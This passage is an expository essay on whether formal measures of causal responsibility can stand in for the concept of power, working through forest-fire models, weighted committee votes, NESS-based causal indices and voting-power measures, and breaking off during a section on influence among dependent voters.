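# Can Causal Responsibility Replace Power? Having Power, Using It, and Being a Cause

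## Power, its exercise, and the causes of a particular event

Power in its broadest sense is an agent's ability to bring about or prevent something if it chooses, whether or not it ever does. The agent may be a person, a committee or a state. A woman who can swim, for example, still has that ability while she sits at her desk, which distinguishes her from a colleague who never learned. An exercise of power is a particular occasion on which an agent uses such an ability.

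An actual cause is an event that helped to produce a particular outcome that occurred. For example, a rock broke a bottle, or six votes carried a motion. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have developed formal tests for actual causes and scores for how much each cause contributed. These tools appeal to people who study power because events leave records, unlike most unused abilities. Several well-known political scientists had already held that claims about power are really claims about causes. If they are right, researchers might drop the word "power" and work out its distribution from records of who caused what.

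### Power as ability

In *Power* (2nd ed., 2002; first published 1987), the political philosopher Peter Morriss asks why people have concepts of power. He finds that they use them for several purposes, and that for each purpose power is best thought of as a form of ability.

Lukes (2021), in the enlarged edition of *Power: A Radical View*, describes three purposes for which people use the concept of power. First, people need to know what others can do for them or to them. Morriss cites Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. Second, people refer to power when they settle who was responsible for something. An alibi, for example, works by showing that the accused could not have done it. Third, they judge societies by how well members can meet their own needs. The bribery example is awkward for anyone who would rather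 talk about causes, because the briber needs to know what an official can do before the official has done anything. What the official caused last year is only evidence of that.

Morriss takes the next step in his argument from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, who in 1975 described two mistakes about powers. One is to reduce a power to its exercise. Kenny's example is Hume, who called the distinction between a power and its exercise wholly frivolous. The other is to reduce a power to its vehicle, meaning whatever in a thing gives rise to the power, as alcohol gives whisky its power to intoxicate. Kenny found this mistake in Descartes, who tried to identify all the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties. Morriss called these mistakes the exercise fallacy and the vehicle fallacy.

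Distinguished scholars of politics have committed both fallacies. Lukes finds the exercise fallacy in Robert Dahl and Nelson Polsby, who in effect equated power with success in decision-making, so that the powerful are those who win when preferences conflict. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, connects the label with an objection that Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz made in 1962, that a dominant actor may keep an outcome off the agenda without any visible action. Lukes admits that his own essay of 1974 dealt entirely with the exercise of power. For the vehicle fallacy, he points to sociologists who equate power with wealth or status and to military analysts who equate it with weapons. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam but did not have the power to get what it wanted there. Keith Dowding replies in Dowding (2008), *Power, Capability and Ableness*,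 that equating power with resources is not a fallacy if one measures the resources relationally. Winning and owning things are both good evidence of power, but the two fallacies treat that evidence as power itself.

Morriss also distinguishes *ability*, which is what an agent could do in suitable conditions, from *ableness*, which is what it can do in its actual conditions. If the pool is empty, a woman who can swim still has the ability to swim a length but lacks the ableness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) draws much the same distinction between general and specific ability. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with ball and racquet has both, but miles from any court she has only the general ability. An agent can gain or lose ableness without changing at all. Lukes gives the example of a voter whose vote is decisive only because of how the others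 happen to vote. If one of them switches sides, she may lose her ableness to decide the matter, though she has the same vote and the same rights as before.

An ability also differs from a tendency or propensity, which shows in how often something happens when the conditions for it are present. A cashier who could empty the till on any evening, but in thirty years never does, has the ability to do it and, as far as anyone can tell, no propensity to. Kenny, following Aristotle, explains this by saying that human powers are typically two-way. A person who has every external condition for using a power may still choose not to use it, whereas fire that meets dry wood burns it. Kenny noticed exceptions, such as that someone who knows French cannot choose not to understand a French sentence spoken in her hearing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore counts speaking French as an ability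 and understanding it as another kind of power, since only speaking relates an agent to an action.

Philosophers have tried to say what an ability is without using the word "can". The best-known attempt is the conditional analysis, on which a person has the ability to do something if and only if she would do it if she tried. It has many critics. Someone with a severe phobia of spiders might well pick one up if she tried, yet be unable to bring herself to try, and it seems wrong to credit her with the ability. No replacement is generally accepted. This matters because one version of the claim that power is causation uses the word "could", and so needs an account of what "could" means.

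### Finding the causes of one event

Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, introduces causal models with the example of a forest that burns after a thunderstorm and an arsonist's visit. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that specify how each depends on others. In this example, the variables L (lightning), MD (a dropped match) and FF (the forest fire) each take the value 1 for yes or 0 for no. If either lightning or a match is enough to start the fire, the equation is FF = max(L, MD). If the wood is so wet that it takes both, the equation is FF = min(L, MD). The equals sign works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. The values of L and MD determine FF, but if a volcano started the fire, that would not change whether anyone had dropped a match.

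The equations let one compute what would have happened if something had been different. To find out what would have happened without the match, one replaces the model's equation for MD with MD = 0, leaves the other equations unchanged and solves again. This gives the simplest test of causation, known in law as the but-for test, by which an event is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. The test works well in the wet forest, where there would have been no fire without the match and none without the lightning. It fails in the dry forest, where either one alone would have burned the forest, so neither passes and by this test the fire has no cause.

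The but-for test fails in the same way for any comfortable majority. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern 2018), which dates back to 2004, describes an election in which Mr. B beats Mr. G by eleven votes to none. If any one voter had switched, Mr. B would still have won by ten to one, so on the but-for test nobody's vote was a cause of his victory.

The legal scholar Richard Wright answered this difficulty in the 1980s with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". An event is a cause if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Any six of the eleven votes are enough to elect Mr. B, but five are not, so each vote in a set of six is a cause. Every vote belongs to some set of six, so all eleven are causes. The dropped match in the dry forest also counts as a cause, because it is a necessary element of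 a set that contains the match, the dry wood and the air but not the lightning. Halpern thinks the NESS test is perhaps the closest legal work to his own. His general complaint about definitions in ordinary words is that the reader has to work out what counts as a "sufficient condition" or as a "part" of one.

Halpern's own definition, developed with Judea Pearl, relaxes the but-for idea. The test is whether the outcome would have depended on the event *under some contingency*, that is, after certain other facts have been changed. If five of the eleven votes are moved to Mr. G, Mr. B wins by only six to five. He then needs each of his six remaining votes, so each counts as a cause of his actual victory.

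Without further conditions, this definition would count too many events as causes. In the standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it; Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Under the contingency that Billy does not throw, the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. But under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, it depends on Billy's, and we would not say that Billy broke the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require, roughly, that the event still bring about the outcome under the contingency when any of the intermediate steps are set back to their actual values. If Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and we hold fixed the fact that his rock did not hit, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause. A last condition excludes irrelevant additions, so Suzy's throwing and sneezing is not a cause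 when her throwing suffices.

Whether Billy's throw counts as a cause depends on how much detail the model contains. If the model has variables only for the two throws and the bottle, and none for whose rock hit, Billy's throw is as much a cause as Suzy's. Halpern accepts that an event is a cause only relative to a model and that his definition does not pick the right model. He considers it a merit that people who disagree about a cause must then argue about which model better describes the world. That seems fair for causation, but anyone who hopes to settle disputes about power by computing causes will still have to settle part of the dispute when choosing the variables.

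### Degrees of responsibility and of blame

Causation as defined so far is all or nothing, so a voter in a landslide is as much a cause as a voter in a close contest. To distinguish these voters, Chockler and Halpern define the *degree of responsibility* of an event for an outcome as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. If the event was not a cause, the degree is 0. In the eleven-to-nothing vote, N is 5, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a vote of 1001 to nothing, N is 500, so the degree is 1/501. The 8–3 row below shows a case in between.

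| Result | Changes needed before one vote is critical | Each winning voter | Each losing voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | (none) |
| 1001–0 | 500 | 1/501 | (none) |

The responsibility score measures how far an event was from being decisive. In Chockler and Halpern's words, it reflects "to some extent whether or not there are other potential causes". The scores don't add up to a fixed total. The five winners of a 5–4 vote each have a score of 1, for a total of 5, while the scores of the eleven unanimous voters total a little under 2.

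The degree of responsibility also depends on which contingencies one allows. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1/2 because one change (Billy does not throw) makes the bottle's shattering depend on her throw. If one could hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit, no change from what actually happened would be needed, and Suzy's degree would be 1. The figure of 1/2 therefore requires a refinement they describe, which excludes such settings as unreasonable because a perfectly accurate thrower who throws at an intact bottle does not miss.

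Responsibility in this sense assumes that all the facts are known. *Degree of blame* also depends on what the agent knew, or should have known. It is the expected degree of responsibility across the situations the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each. Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds a live bullet, the other nine hold blanks, and no marksman knows which he has. All ten shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the bullet has degree of responsibility 1 for the death, and the other nine have 0. Each has degree of blame 1/10, because each had a one in ten chance of having degree of responsibility 1.

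Nine of those men could not have killed the prisoner with the rifles they held. However good their aim, they lacked what Morriss calls ableness, yet they have the same degree of blame as the man who killed him. This is not a flaw in the definition, which concerns what a person could reasonably expect from his action. But such an expected score depends on the agent's information, and the agent may be wrong about what he is able to do.

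Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the agent's alternative actions out of their definitions, though they think a moral judgement has to consider both. They write that Truman was without question partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that whether his decision was reprehensible also depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed. The score does not settle what else he could have done, which is a question about his powers.

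### From Hobbes to Riker

The idea that power is a kind of causation dates back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held in *De Corpore* (1655) that cause and power are the same thing under different names. In his account, people call it a cause when the effect has already been produced and a power when the effect is still to come. An agent has the power to produce an effect when it has everything the effect requires of the agent.

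According to Parietti, the idea first gained serious attention in the social science that followed the Second World War. James March treated influence as a causal notion in 1955, and Herbert Simon and Robert Dahl followed in 1957. William Riker joined them in 1964, and in 1968 Dahl wrote that the causal relation is the closest equivalent to the power relation. The idea appealed partly because causal claims seemed testable to political scientists, and Dahl wanted to make power a measurable quantity.

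Dahl's 1957 definition is still the one most people quote: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. The definition concerns what A can get B to do, but Dahl's method was to look at decisions and count whose preferences had prevailed, which records what people did get others to do. This shift is easy to miss, and much of the later quarrel about the exercise fallacy seems to come from it. By 1966 March had lost faith in power, calling it "a disappointing concept" that helped surprisingly little in models of complex social choice.

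### Two theses

The claim that power is causation can therefore mean either of two things, and they have very different prospects.

On the *strong thesis*, instead of saying that an agent has power over some matter, it is enough to say what the agent has caused, perhaps with a degree of responsibility. On the *weak thesis*, "A has power" means "A could cause". The philosopher Matthew Braham defended a view of this kind in 2008. Older writers often conflated the two theses, as though "can cause" and "did cause" differed only in tense.

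Lukes's account of power gives the strong thesis some support, despite the example of the swimmer at her desk. He argues that attributing power also means attributing at least partial responsibility, and that the point of locating power is to fix responsibility for consequences. If so, a good measure of responsibility should go some way towards measuring power. Morriss had allowed only that you can deny responsibility by showing that you lacked power, which Lukes thinks does not go far enough. But Lukes's own argument infers responsibility from power, so one has to know what people were able to do before holding them responsible. On his view, calling something an exercise of power assumes that the agent could have acted differently, and people in strategic positions are responsible for failing to make changes that they were able to make.

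A defender of the strong thesis can also point out that omissions can be causes. In the wet forest example, a fire takes both lightning and a match. If lightning strikes but the arsonist keeps his matches in his pocket, nothing burns. There would have been a fire had he dropped one, so his not dropping it is a but-for cause of the forest's survival, with degree of responsibility 1. He therefore seems to be causally responsible for an outcome even though he did not use his power to start a fire.

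A man with no matches would also have MD = 0, so the same equations give him the same score as the man who has matches. A richer model can distinguish them by using one variable for whether the man has matches and another for whether he decides to use them. The decision not to drop a match still scores 1 for the man with matches, but it scores 1/2 for the man without, because one other fact must change before his decision matters. This works only because whoever built the model first found out which man was able to start a fire and included that fact. Even then, the man who could not have started a fire gets a responsibility score of 1/2.

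Being a cause also does not show that an agent had much power. Each of the eleven voters who elected Mr. B was a cause of his victory, but none of them could have prevented it, given the other ten votes. In a weak sense, people are able to do whatever they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a person who rolls a six with a fair die and so was able to roll one. But most people who ask about power want to know about abilities that the agent has some control over, and a single six is poor evidence of such an ability.

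The weak thesis avoids the exercise fallacy, since an agent may be able to cause something that it never causes. It is also quite plausible, because power over outcomes is presumably power to make a difference to them, and theories of causation can provide a fairly precise account of making a difference. One can also apply the causal tests to events that have not happened and count those in which an agent would be decisive, which is roughly how power indices for voting bodies work.

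But the weak thesis still uses the word "could". Parietti argues that nearly all definitions of power are circular because "can" just means "has the power to", so defining power by what an agent can do uses the idea in its own definition. Causal models do not supply a non-circular account of what an agent can do. They allow each variable to be set to any value in its range, in Halpern's words, "by some means (not specified in the model)". Lightning and the match each have two possible values, but the equations do not show that somebody could choose the match's value while nobody could choose the lightning's. Accepting the weak thesis means accepting that powers are powers to cause, but one still has to find out which powers an agent has, and a list of past causes is only part of the evidence.

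In *The role of power in social explanation*, Menge (2018) raises a different doubt that bears on both theses. He questions whether "power" names any stable causal capacity, meaning one that, like aspirin's capacity to relieve headaches, makes its contribution across a wide range of circumstances even when other factors interfere. Suppose a boss can make her employees work late because they fear dismissal, but her dismissals have taken effect only because everyone in the company is fond of her and cannot bear to see her sad. She can affect what her employees do, but she would lose this ability if she became a little less lovable, and it explains nothing about bosses in general. Menge examines three proposals for what might underlie power across many settings, namely the ability to use force, access to resources and collective acceptance, and argues that each fails. He does not regard this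 result as decisive against every possible theory.

Menge argues against power as a general explanation of social life, but he grants that the boss has her ability. His argument gives no reason to prefer the strong thesis, because a record of the evenings when her staff stayed late would be just as poor a guide to other offices, and to her own office once the affection had gone. It does give a reason to distrust any bare statement that an agent "has power". A checkable claim names the outcome that the agent could bring about or prevent and the conditions under which it could do so.

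## A committee vote: sharing out causal responsibility

A committee's voting rules assign a result to every possible combination of votes, which makes it unusually easy to say what its members could bring about, and under what conditions. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees 2009) uses the example of a committee whose members cast different numbers of votes, as in the EU's Council of Ministers. Voter A has 35 votes, B has 20, and C, D and E have 15 each. A proposal needs at least 51 of the 100 votes to pass. Suppose A, B and C vote yes and D and E vote no. The proposal then passes by 70 votes to 30.

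Braham and van Hees propose a way to measure how much each person's action contributed to an outcome that has occurred. The strong thesis would replace statements about power with statements about causes. If it is right, we should be able to work out roughly what each voter was able to do from the figures this measure gives for the vote, but we can't do so for C, D and E.

### Power before the vote

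A voter is *critical* if, given how the others vote, she could change the result by changing her own vote. The *Penrose-Banzhaf measure* of her power is the share of possible combinations of the others' votes in which she is critical. Lionel Penrose published the idea in 1946, and the lawyer John Banzhaf came to it independently in the 1960s through the principle of "one person, one vote". Felsenthal and Machover (2005) recount these repeated inventions in *Voting power measurement*.

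For each voter, the other four can vote in 16 ways (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). A has 35 votes, so she is critical whenever the others who vote yes hold between 16 and 50 votes in total. The proposal fails if they hold fewer and passes if they hold more, however A votes.

| Voter | Votes | Others' yes votes that make the voter critical | Combinations that supply them | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 16 to 50 | B alone (1); B and one of C, D, E (3); two of C, D, E (3); B and two of C, D, E (3); C, D and E (1) | 11/16 |
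| B | 20 | 31 to 50 | A alone (1); A and one of C, D, E (3); C, D and E (1) | 5/16 |
| C | 15 | 36 to 50 | A and D (1); A and E (1); B, D and E (1) | 3/16 |

D and E hold as many votes as C, so each also has a measure of 3/16. A has less than twice as many votes as B but more than twice as much power, so vote counts are a poor substitute for this calculation. The definition in *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) counts complete votes, including the voter's own. This doubles the numerator and the denominator (A is critical in 22 of 32 cases) but leaves the fraction unchanged, because whether a voter is critical doesn't depend on how she votes.

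Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, explain that the measure is usually interpreted as the probability that a voter will be critical if everyone is equally likely to vote either way and votes are uncorrelated. Real committees do not meet these assumptions, and voters who follow one another raise further problems, but the assumptions serve to isolate the power that comes from the rules alone. The sociologist James Coleman made the same distinction in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968). He warned that an analysis of the power given by the rules is a useful input to predictions of behaviour, but not a basis for them.

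In Morriss's terms, C's ableness is whether C can decide the matter in one particular combination of votes. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure counts the possible combinations in which C would have that ableness. There are three, and the actual vote was not one of them.

### Causes after the vote

Under the NESS test, a vote must be necessary to some sufficient set of the votes actually cast to be a cause. Two sets of yes votes were sufficient here, those of A and B (55) and those of A, B and C (70). A and C together have 50, one short. The votes of A and B are necessary to both sets, and C's is necessary to neither. D and E did not vote yes, so neither belongs to a sufficient set. The causal shares are therefore 1/2 for A, 1/2 for B, and 0 for C, D and E.

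A and B get equal shares although A has more than twice B's power. Braham and van Hees think this is right for a single occasion, because A's 35 votes could not have passed the proposal without B's 20. But the causal shares don't reflect that A could also have passed it with any two of C, D and E, while B would have needed all three to pass it without A.

Chockler and Halpern also give A and B equal scores, since each was critical and so has degree of responsibility 1. They suggest weighting people's contributions in some cases. In one example, a porch that can bear 999 pounds collapses when one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on it and another dumps 100. They put both people's unweighted degree at 1/2. But the porch would have held either load alone, so by their own definition each person was critical and should get 1. The weighted formula also gives both people 1, and it would do the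 same for A and B.

C's score is 0 only because of how the others voted. The next table gives the causal shares, calculated with Braham and van Hees's preferred index, for several ways the committee might have passed the proposal.

| Who votes yes | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, C, D | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A, B, C, D | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0 |
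| B, C, D, E | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All five | 11/25 | 5/25 | 3/25 | 3/25 | 3/25 |

C votes yes in every row and has the same power throughout, yet C's share ranges from 0 to 1/3. In the fourth row, A, the most powerful member, has a share of 0 because A voted no.

A small change to the rules has a similar effect. Suppose the committee lowers its quota to 50 votes. Every voter's Penrose-Banzhaf measure stays the same, because the lower quota makes proposals easier to pass but harder to block, and in this committee the two effects cancel. But A and C can now pass the proposal without B. If everyone votes as before, C's causal share rises from 0 to 1/5, A's rises to 3/5 and B's falls to 1/5.

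A defender of the strong thesis might reply that one vote is a small sample and that C's average share over many votes would reflect C's power. That would be true only if the others' votes varied enough. If A and B always voted yes and D and E always voted no, C would score 0 every time, even though C's vote would be decisive if B and D both switched sides.

Braham and van Hees suggest that C may still be blameworthy if the proposal foreseeably harms a third party, because it was luck that C's vote was not a cause. If D had also voted yes, A, C and D would have had 65 votes together, which would have been sufficient only with C's 15. On this view, blame requires only that the voter's choice would have contributed under some possible combination of votes. To explain why C is to blame, they have to return to how people could have voted.

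### Two ways of counting causes

It isn't obvious that anything can be more or less of a cause. Braham and van Hees raise this objection themselves, comparing being a cause to being pregnant, which doesn't come in degrees. They answer that an action either is or isn't necessary to a given sufficient set, but that we can count these sets, and one action may be necessary to more of them than another.

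They call a set of actions *sufficient* if the outcome follows whatever everyone else does. A sufficient set is *minimally sufficient* if every member is necessary for the set to be sufficient, and *critically sufficient* if at least one member is. In the committee, the votes of A and B form a minimally sufficient set. Adding C's vote gives a set that is critically but not minimally sufficient, because A's and B's votes are sufficient without it.

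The strong version of the NESS test, which is the usual one in the literature, counts only minimally sufficient sets. The weak version counts every set in which the action is critical. Each version yields an index:

- Strong index: the number of minimally sufficient sets that contain the person's action, divided by the sum of these numbers for everyone.
- Weak index: the number of sufficient sets in which the person's action is critical, divided by the sum of these numbers for everyone.

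Either way the shares add up to 1. The two indices agree about the vote by A, B and C, so Braham and van Hees choose between the indices using another committee, which has five voters. It adopts option x if voter 1 votes for x, or if at least three of the other four do. All five vote for x.

Voter 1's vote is enough by itself, so voter 1 belongs to only one minimally sufficient set, which contains no one else. The other four voters can form four minimally sufficient sets of three, and each voter belongs to three of them. The memberships total 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13, so the strong index gives the smallest share, 1/13, to the one voter who could carry the decision alone, and 3/13 to each of the others.

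The weak index also counts sets in which voter 1 is critical but the other members are not. Voter 1 is critical in 11 sets, made up of one with voter 1 alone, four with one other voter and six with two others. Each of the other voters is still critical in only three sets. The total is now 23, so voter 1 gets 11/23 and the others get 3/23 each.

Braham and van Hees prefer the weak index because voter 1 can do anything the other voters can do to get x adopted, and can do it alone. This is a good reason, but it is about power. Both indices use the same list of votes and the same list of causes. Braham and van Hees chose between two measures of causation by asking which one fitted what the voters were able to do.

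Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility gives all five voters the same score, 1/3, because voter 1 becomes critical once two of the others switch, and each of the others becomes critical once voter 1 and one more person switch. Braham and van Hees note that this score does not measure a person's share in bringing about the outcome, and Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

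### A power index for actions already performed

Both causation indices have counterparts among the indices of voting power. The *Holler index*, which Manfred Holler introduced in 1982, uses minimal winning coalitions, which are groups that can pass a proposal but could not if any member left. It counts the minimal winning coalitions that include a given voter, then divides that count by the sum of the counts for all voters. The *normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index* is calculated in the same way, but it counts the winning coalitions in which the voter is critical. For voters A to E in the committee, these counts are 11, 5, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 25, so A's index is 11/25.

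Braham and van Hees prove that their causation indices are these same power indices, calculated for a different game. The players in this game are the actions that people performed, and a set of actions wins if it was sufficient for the actual outcome. The strong index equals the Holler index, and the weak index equals the normalised Penrose-Banzhaf index. A person's causal contribution is the sum of the power values of the actions she performed. Braham and van Hees quote Hobbes's remark that power and cause are the same thing.

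Hobbes's remark suggests a closer connection than the theorem establishes. If all five members vote yes, all five yes votes are players in the new game, which then has the same winning coalitions as the committee. That is why the last row of the table above matches the members' normalised power. Each no vote removes a player. When only A, B and C vote yes, the new game loses D and E and every coalition that includes either of them. A and B then each have a veto, and C makes no difference, because C's power in the committee came entirely from coalitions that include D or E.

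Even after a unanimous vote, we need the members' weights and the quota to calculate their shares of causal responsibility. The record shows that all five voted yes, but not which smaller groups would have been enough. Anyone who has the weights and the quota can calculate every member's power without waiting for a vote.

Braham and van Hees have a good reason to leave out actions that nobody performed. They reject the view that a cause is whatever makes an outcome more probable, citing an example from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone plants bombs on two aeroplanes, only one goes off, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster". The unexploded bomb made that headline more likely but did not cause it. An explanation of the headline should therefore leave that bomb out, although anyone responsible for airport security still has to take it into account.

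Abizadeh and Vetta use causes to measure power while still considering the alternatives. They object that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure counts only cases in which a voter is critical. In a 3–0 vote under majority rule nobody is critical, but they think each voter has used her power and contributed to the result. To measure this contribution, they consider the three cases in which one yes-voter votes no instead and the outcome stays the same. Each voter is critical in two of these cases, so each gets 2/3 for the 3–0 vote. If changing one vote still leaves nobody critical, they repeat the step.

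This method still gives C a score of 0 in the vote that A, B and C won, because C's is the only yes vote that one can remove without defeating the proposal. But Abizadeh and Vetta define power as the average of such scores over every possible vote, and C's average is above 0 because C is critical in some of them. Their measure therefore supports the weak thesis, on which power is what an agent could cause, but it does not support inferring C's power from what C did cause.

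### Shares of a fixed total

Felsenthal and Machover (2008), in *A Note on Measuring Voters’ Responsibility*, accept the NESS test but object to dividing a fixed total of responsibility among the voters. In one of their examples, three people all vote yes. Each has a causal share of 1/3 under both majority rule and a unanimity rule, even though a single voter could have blocked the proposal only under the unanimity rule. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that responsibility is primarily an absolute amount and that a person's share of it is secondary.

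They also show that a voter's causal share can fall when she casts more votes for a proposal. Seven shareholders hold 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, a proposal needs 11, and all seven vote yes. The largest shareholder's causal share is 11/23, or about 47.8%. She then buys one of the single votes, and in a second vote all the shareholders again vote yes. She now casts seven votes instead of six, but her share falls to 17/36, or about 47.2%. If the votes were quantities of toxin and an authority divided a fixed fine in proportion to causal shares, the worst polluter could reduce its fine by taking over a smaller firm and continuing to dump that firm's toxin.

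Felsenthal and Machover propose Coleman's *power to prevent action* as an absolute measure of responsibility. This is the fraction of passing vote combinations in which the voter's yes vote is critical. Thirteen combinations pass a proposal in the A-to-E committee. Before anyone votes, A's power to prevent action is 11/13, B's is 5/13, and C, D and E have 3/13 each. They use these figures to measure the responsibility of those who voted yes, and assign 0 to those who voted no.

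They then ask which combinations to count after the vote. C is critical in three of the thirteen: with A and D, with A and E, and with B, D and E. Each of these requires a yes vote from D or E, both of whom voted no. If we can count combinations in which no-voters vote yes, C's responsibility is 3/13. Otherwise, only two combinations remain, A with B and A with B and C. A and B are critical in both, so each has responsibility 1, while C has 0.

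Felsenthal and Machover at first leave both options open. If voting no is as much an action as voting yes, it seems arbitrary to imagine one kind of vote changing but not the other. If a no vote is a failure to act, they think one should leave it as it was. They compare this case to Lucrezia Borgia serving Giovanni poisoned mushrooms with harmless wine. The wine would have been enough to kill him if she had poisoned it too, but it would be odd to conclude that drinking it helped to kill him.

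They prefer the version that gives C 0. They hold that a voter who was critical in the actual vote should never get less responsibility than one who was not, and they construct a six-voter example in which counting all the combinations breaks this rule. The rule holds for the A-to-E committee however its members vote. It seems a sensible rule for responsibility. But the figure of 3/13 was C's power to prevent action, carried over unchanged from before the vote. D and E had the same power and got 0 because they voted no. C's score reflects C's power only in the version that makes the least use of how the members actually voted.

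C's score under Chockler and Halpern's definition depends on a similar choice. The 2004 definition, as written, lets us suppose that B votes no and D votes yes, which makes C's vote critical. That takes two changes, so C's degree of responsibility is 1/3. If D's and E's votes must stay as they were, no changes to the other votes would make C's vote critical, and C's degree is 0.

### A cause without power

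C had power but was not a cause. Braham and van Hees also describe a cause that lacked power, in a case of two firms that pollute a river. Firm 1 dumps two litres of a toxin and Firm 2 dumps half a litre. One litre is enough to kill all the fish, and they die. Firm 2 could not have killed the fish alone. It also could not have saved them, because Firm 1 dumped twice the fatal amount.

Firm 2 nevertheless gets a causal share of 1/5. Braham and van Hees treat each of the five half litres as a separate action, and any two would have been fatal. Each half litre is critical in four sets, one with each of the others, so all five have equal shares. Firm 1 dumped four of them and gets 4/5. They argue that the apparent paradox disappears if one imagines Firm 1 dumping only half a litre, in which case the fish would have died because of Firm 2's contribution.

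The result depends on dividing up the toxin. If each firm's dumping counts as one action, Firm 1's action is sufficient without Firm 2's, Firm 2's is never critical, and the shares are 1 and 0. Braham and van Hees defend the division with a case in which three firms each dump a toxin that is fatal by itself, so each has a share of 1/3. Firm 1 then takes over Firm 3's business and dumps both toxins. Counting one action per firm would give the two remaining firms 1/2 each, although the same toxins have gone into the river. Counting each toxin separately gives Firm 1 a share of 2/3, which seems better.

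But we could divide the committee's votes in the same way. A, B and C cast 70 yes votes between them, and any 51 would have been enough. If each of the 70 is a separate action, A's share is still 1/2, B's falls to 2/7, and C's rises from 0 to 3/14. The natural objection is that C has to cast all 15 votes together, whereas a firm can dump half a litre less. This is a claim about what members and firms are able to do, and we have to settle it before we calculate anyone's causal share.

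Braham and van Hees use the river example to argue against Morriss's view that people can deny responsibility by showing that they lacked power. Firm 2 could not have prevented the harm, but they think it would be wrong to excuse the firm. Someone who agrees with Morriss could reply that Firm 2 was able not to dump its toxin, and that it is to blame for doing so whether or not it is also to blame for the dead fish. Either way, Firm 2's share of 1/5 would be a bad guide for anyone who wanted to save the fish next time, because persuading Firm 2 to stop would not save them if Firm 1 kept dumping.

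C's yes vote has scored 0, 3/13, 3/14 and 1/3, depending on the measure. This variation fits the view of Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), who argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that the causation of particular events does not come in degrees. They accept that each proposed measure tracks something real, such as how close an action was to being necessary, but see no reason to call any one of these *the* degree of causation. They imagine a paper whose guiding idea came from one author, while another put in most of the hours and a third wrote most of the words. Asking who contributed more invites the question "more what?". Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, defends the graded notion, partly because people use it widely, for instance when they ask which of two factories contributed more to polluting a river.

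The committee example does not settle that dispute, but Baron and colleagues' advice to name the feature one cares about is useful whoever is right. If one cares about how often C could decide a vote under these rules, the Penrose-Banzhaf measure gives that directly, and no causal score for a past vote is a substitute.

Braham and van Hees warn that their figures do not in general give degrees of responsibility, since the figures would assign equal shares to an officer who orders a wrongful execution and a superior who could have forbidden it but stayed silent. They also point out that responsibility concerns future events as well as past ones, and that this is vital to understanding our positive duties to others. For that purpose, they write, we would still have to derive "a measure that captures what we can do, not just what we have done".

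## The outvoted minority and the opinion leader: power as expected causal effect

Dividing up the credit for a single result is a poor guide to what each voter was able to do. A better guide might be the average difference a person's vote would make across all the votes that could take place. If that average matches her power, the weak thesis (that power is what an agent could cause) also gives us a way to measure power.

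The Penrose-Banzhaf measure is already an average of this kind, but it treats every combination of votes as equally likely, whereas real voters copy one another and share opinions. Morriss suggested using realistic probabilities to calculate how often a voter would be critical. Bovens and Beisbart (2008), in *Measuring Influence for Dependent Voters*, argue that this doesn't work. Suppose five people decide by majority and always vote the same way, yes half the time and no the other half. Switching one vote never changes the result, so by Morriss's method none of them has any power. But if one of the five is an opinion leader whom the others copy, every result depends on her.

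### The average effect of a vote

Bovens and Beisbart model their own measure on a medical statistic, the average effect of a treatment. Comparing patients who chose a drug with patients who didn't can mislead, because those who chose it may have had better chances anyway. It is better to estimate how much the untreated patients would have gained from the drug and how much the treated patients would have lost without it, then average the two, weighted by group size.

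The same can be done for a vote. If a voter votes no, the relevant difference is the chance that the proposal would have passed had she voted yes, minus the chance that it passes given her no. If she votes yes, it is the chance that the proposal would have failed had she voted no, minus the chance that it fails given her yes. Calling these differences D₀ and D₁, the measure is

D = D₀ × P(she votes no) + D₁ × P(she votes yes).

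The result of the calculation depends on what happens to the other votes when we change hers. Bovens and Beisbart use a causal model to decide this. Votes that hers influences change accordingly, while everything that doesn't depend on her vote stays as it was, including whatever led her to vote as she did.

Suppose three people decide by majority vote. Voter 1 is equally likely to vote yes or no, voter 2 always copies voter 1, and voter 3 votes independently, also with even chances.

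- If voter 1 votes no, so does voter 2, and the proposal fails. If we set voter 1's vote to yes, voter 2 follows and the proposal passes. The chance of passing rises from 0 to 1, so voter 1's measure is 1.
- If voter 2 votes no, voter 1 must have voted no too, and the proposal fails. If we set voter 2's vote to yes, voter 1's no stays in place, because the influence runs only from voter 1 to voter 2. The proposal then passes if voter 3 votes yes, so voter 2's measure is 1/2.
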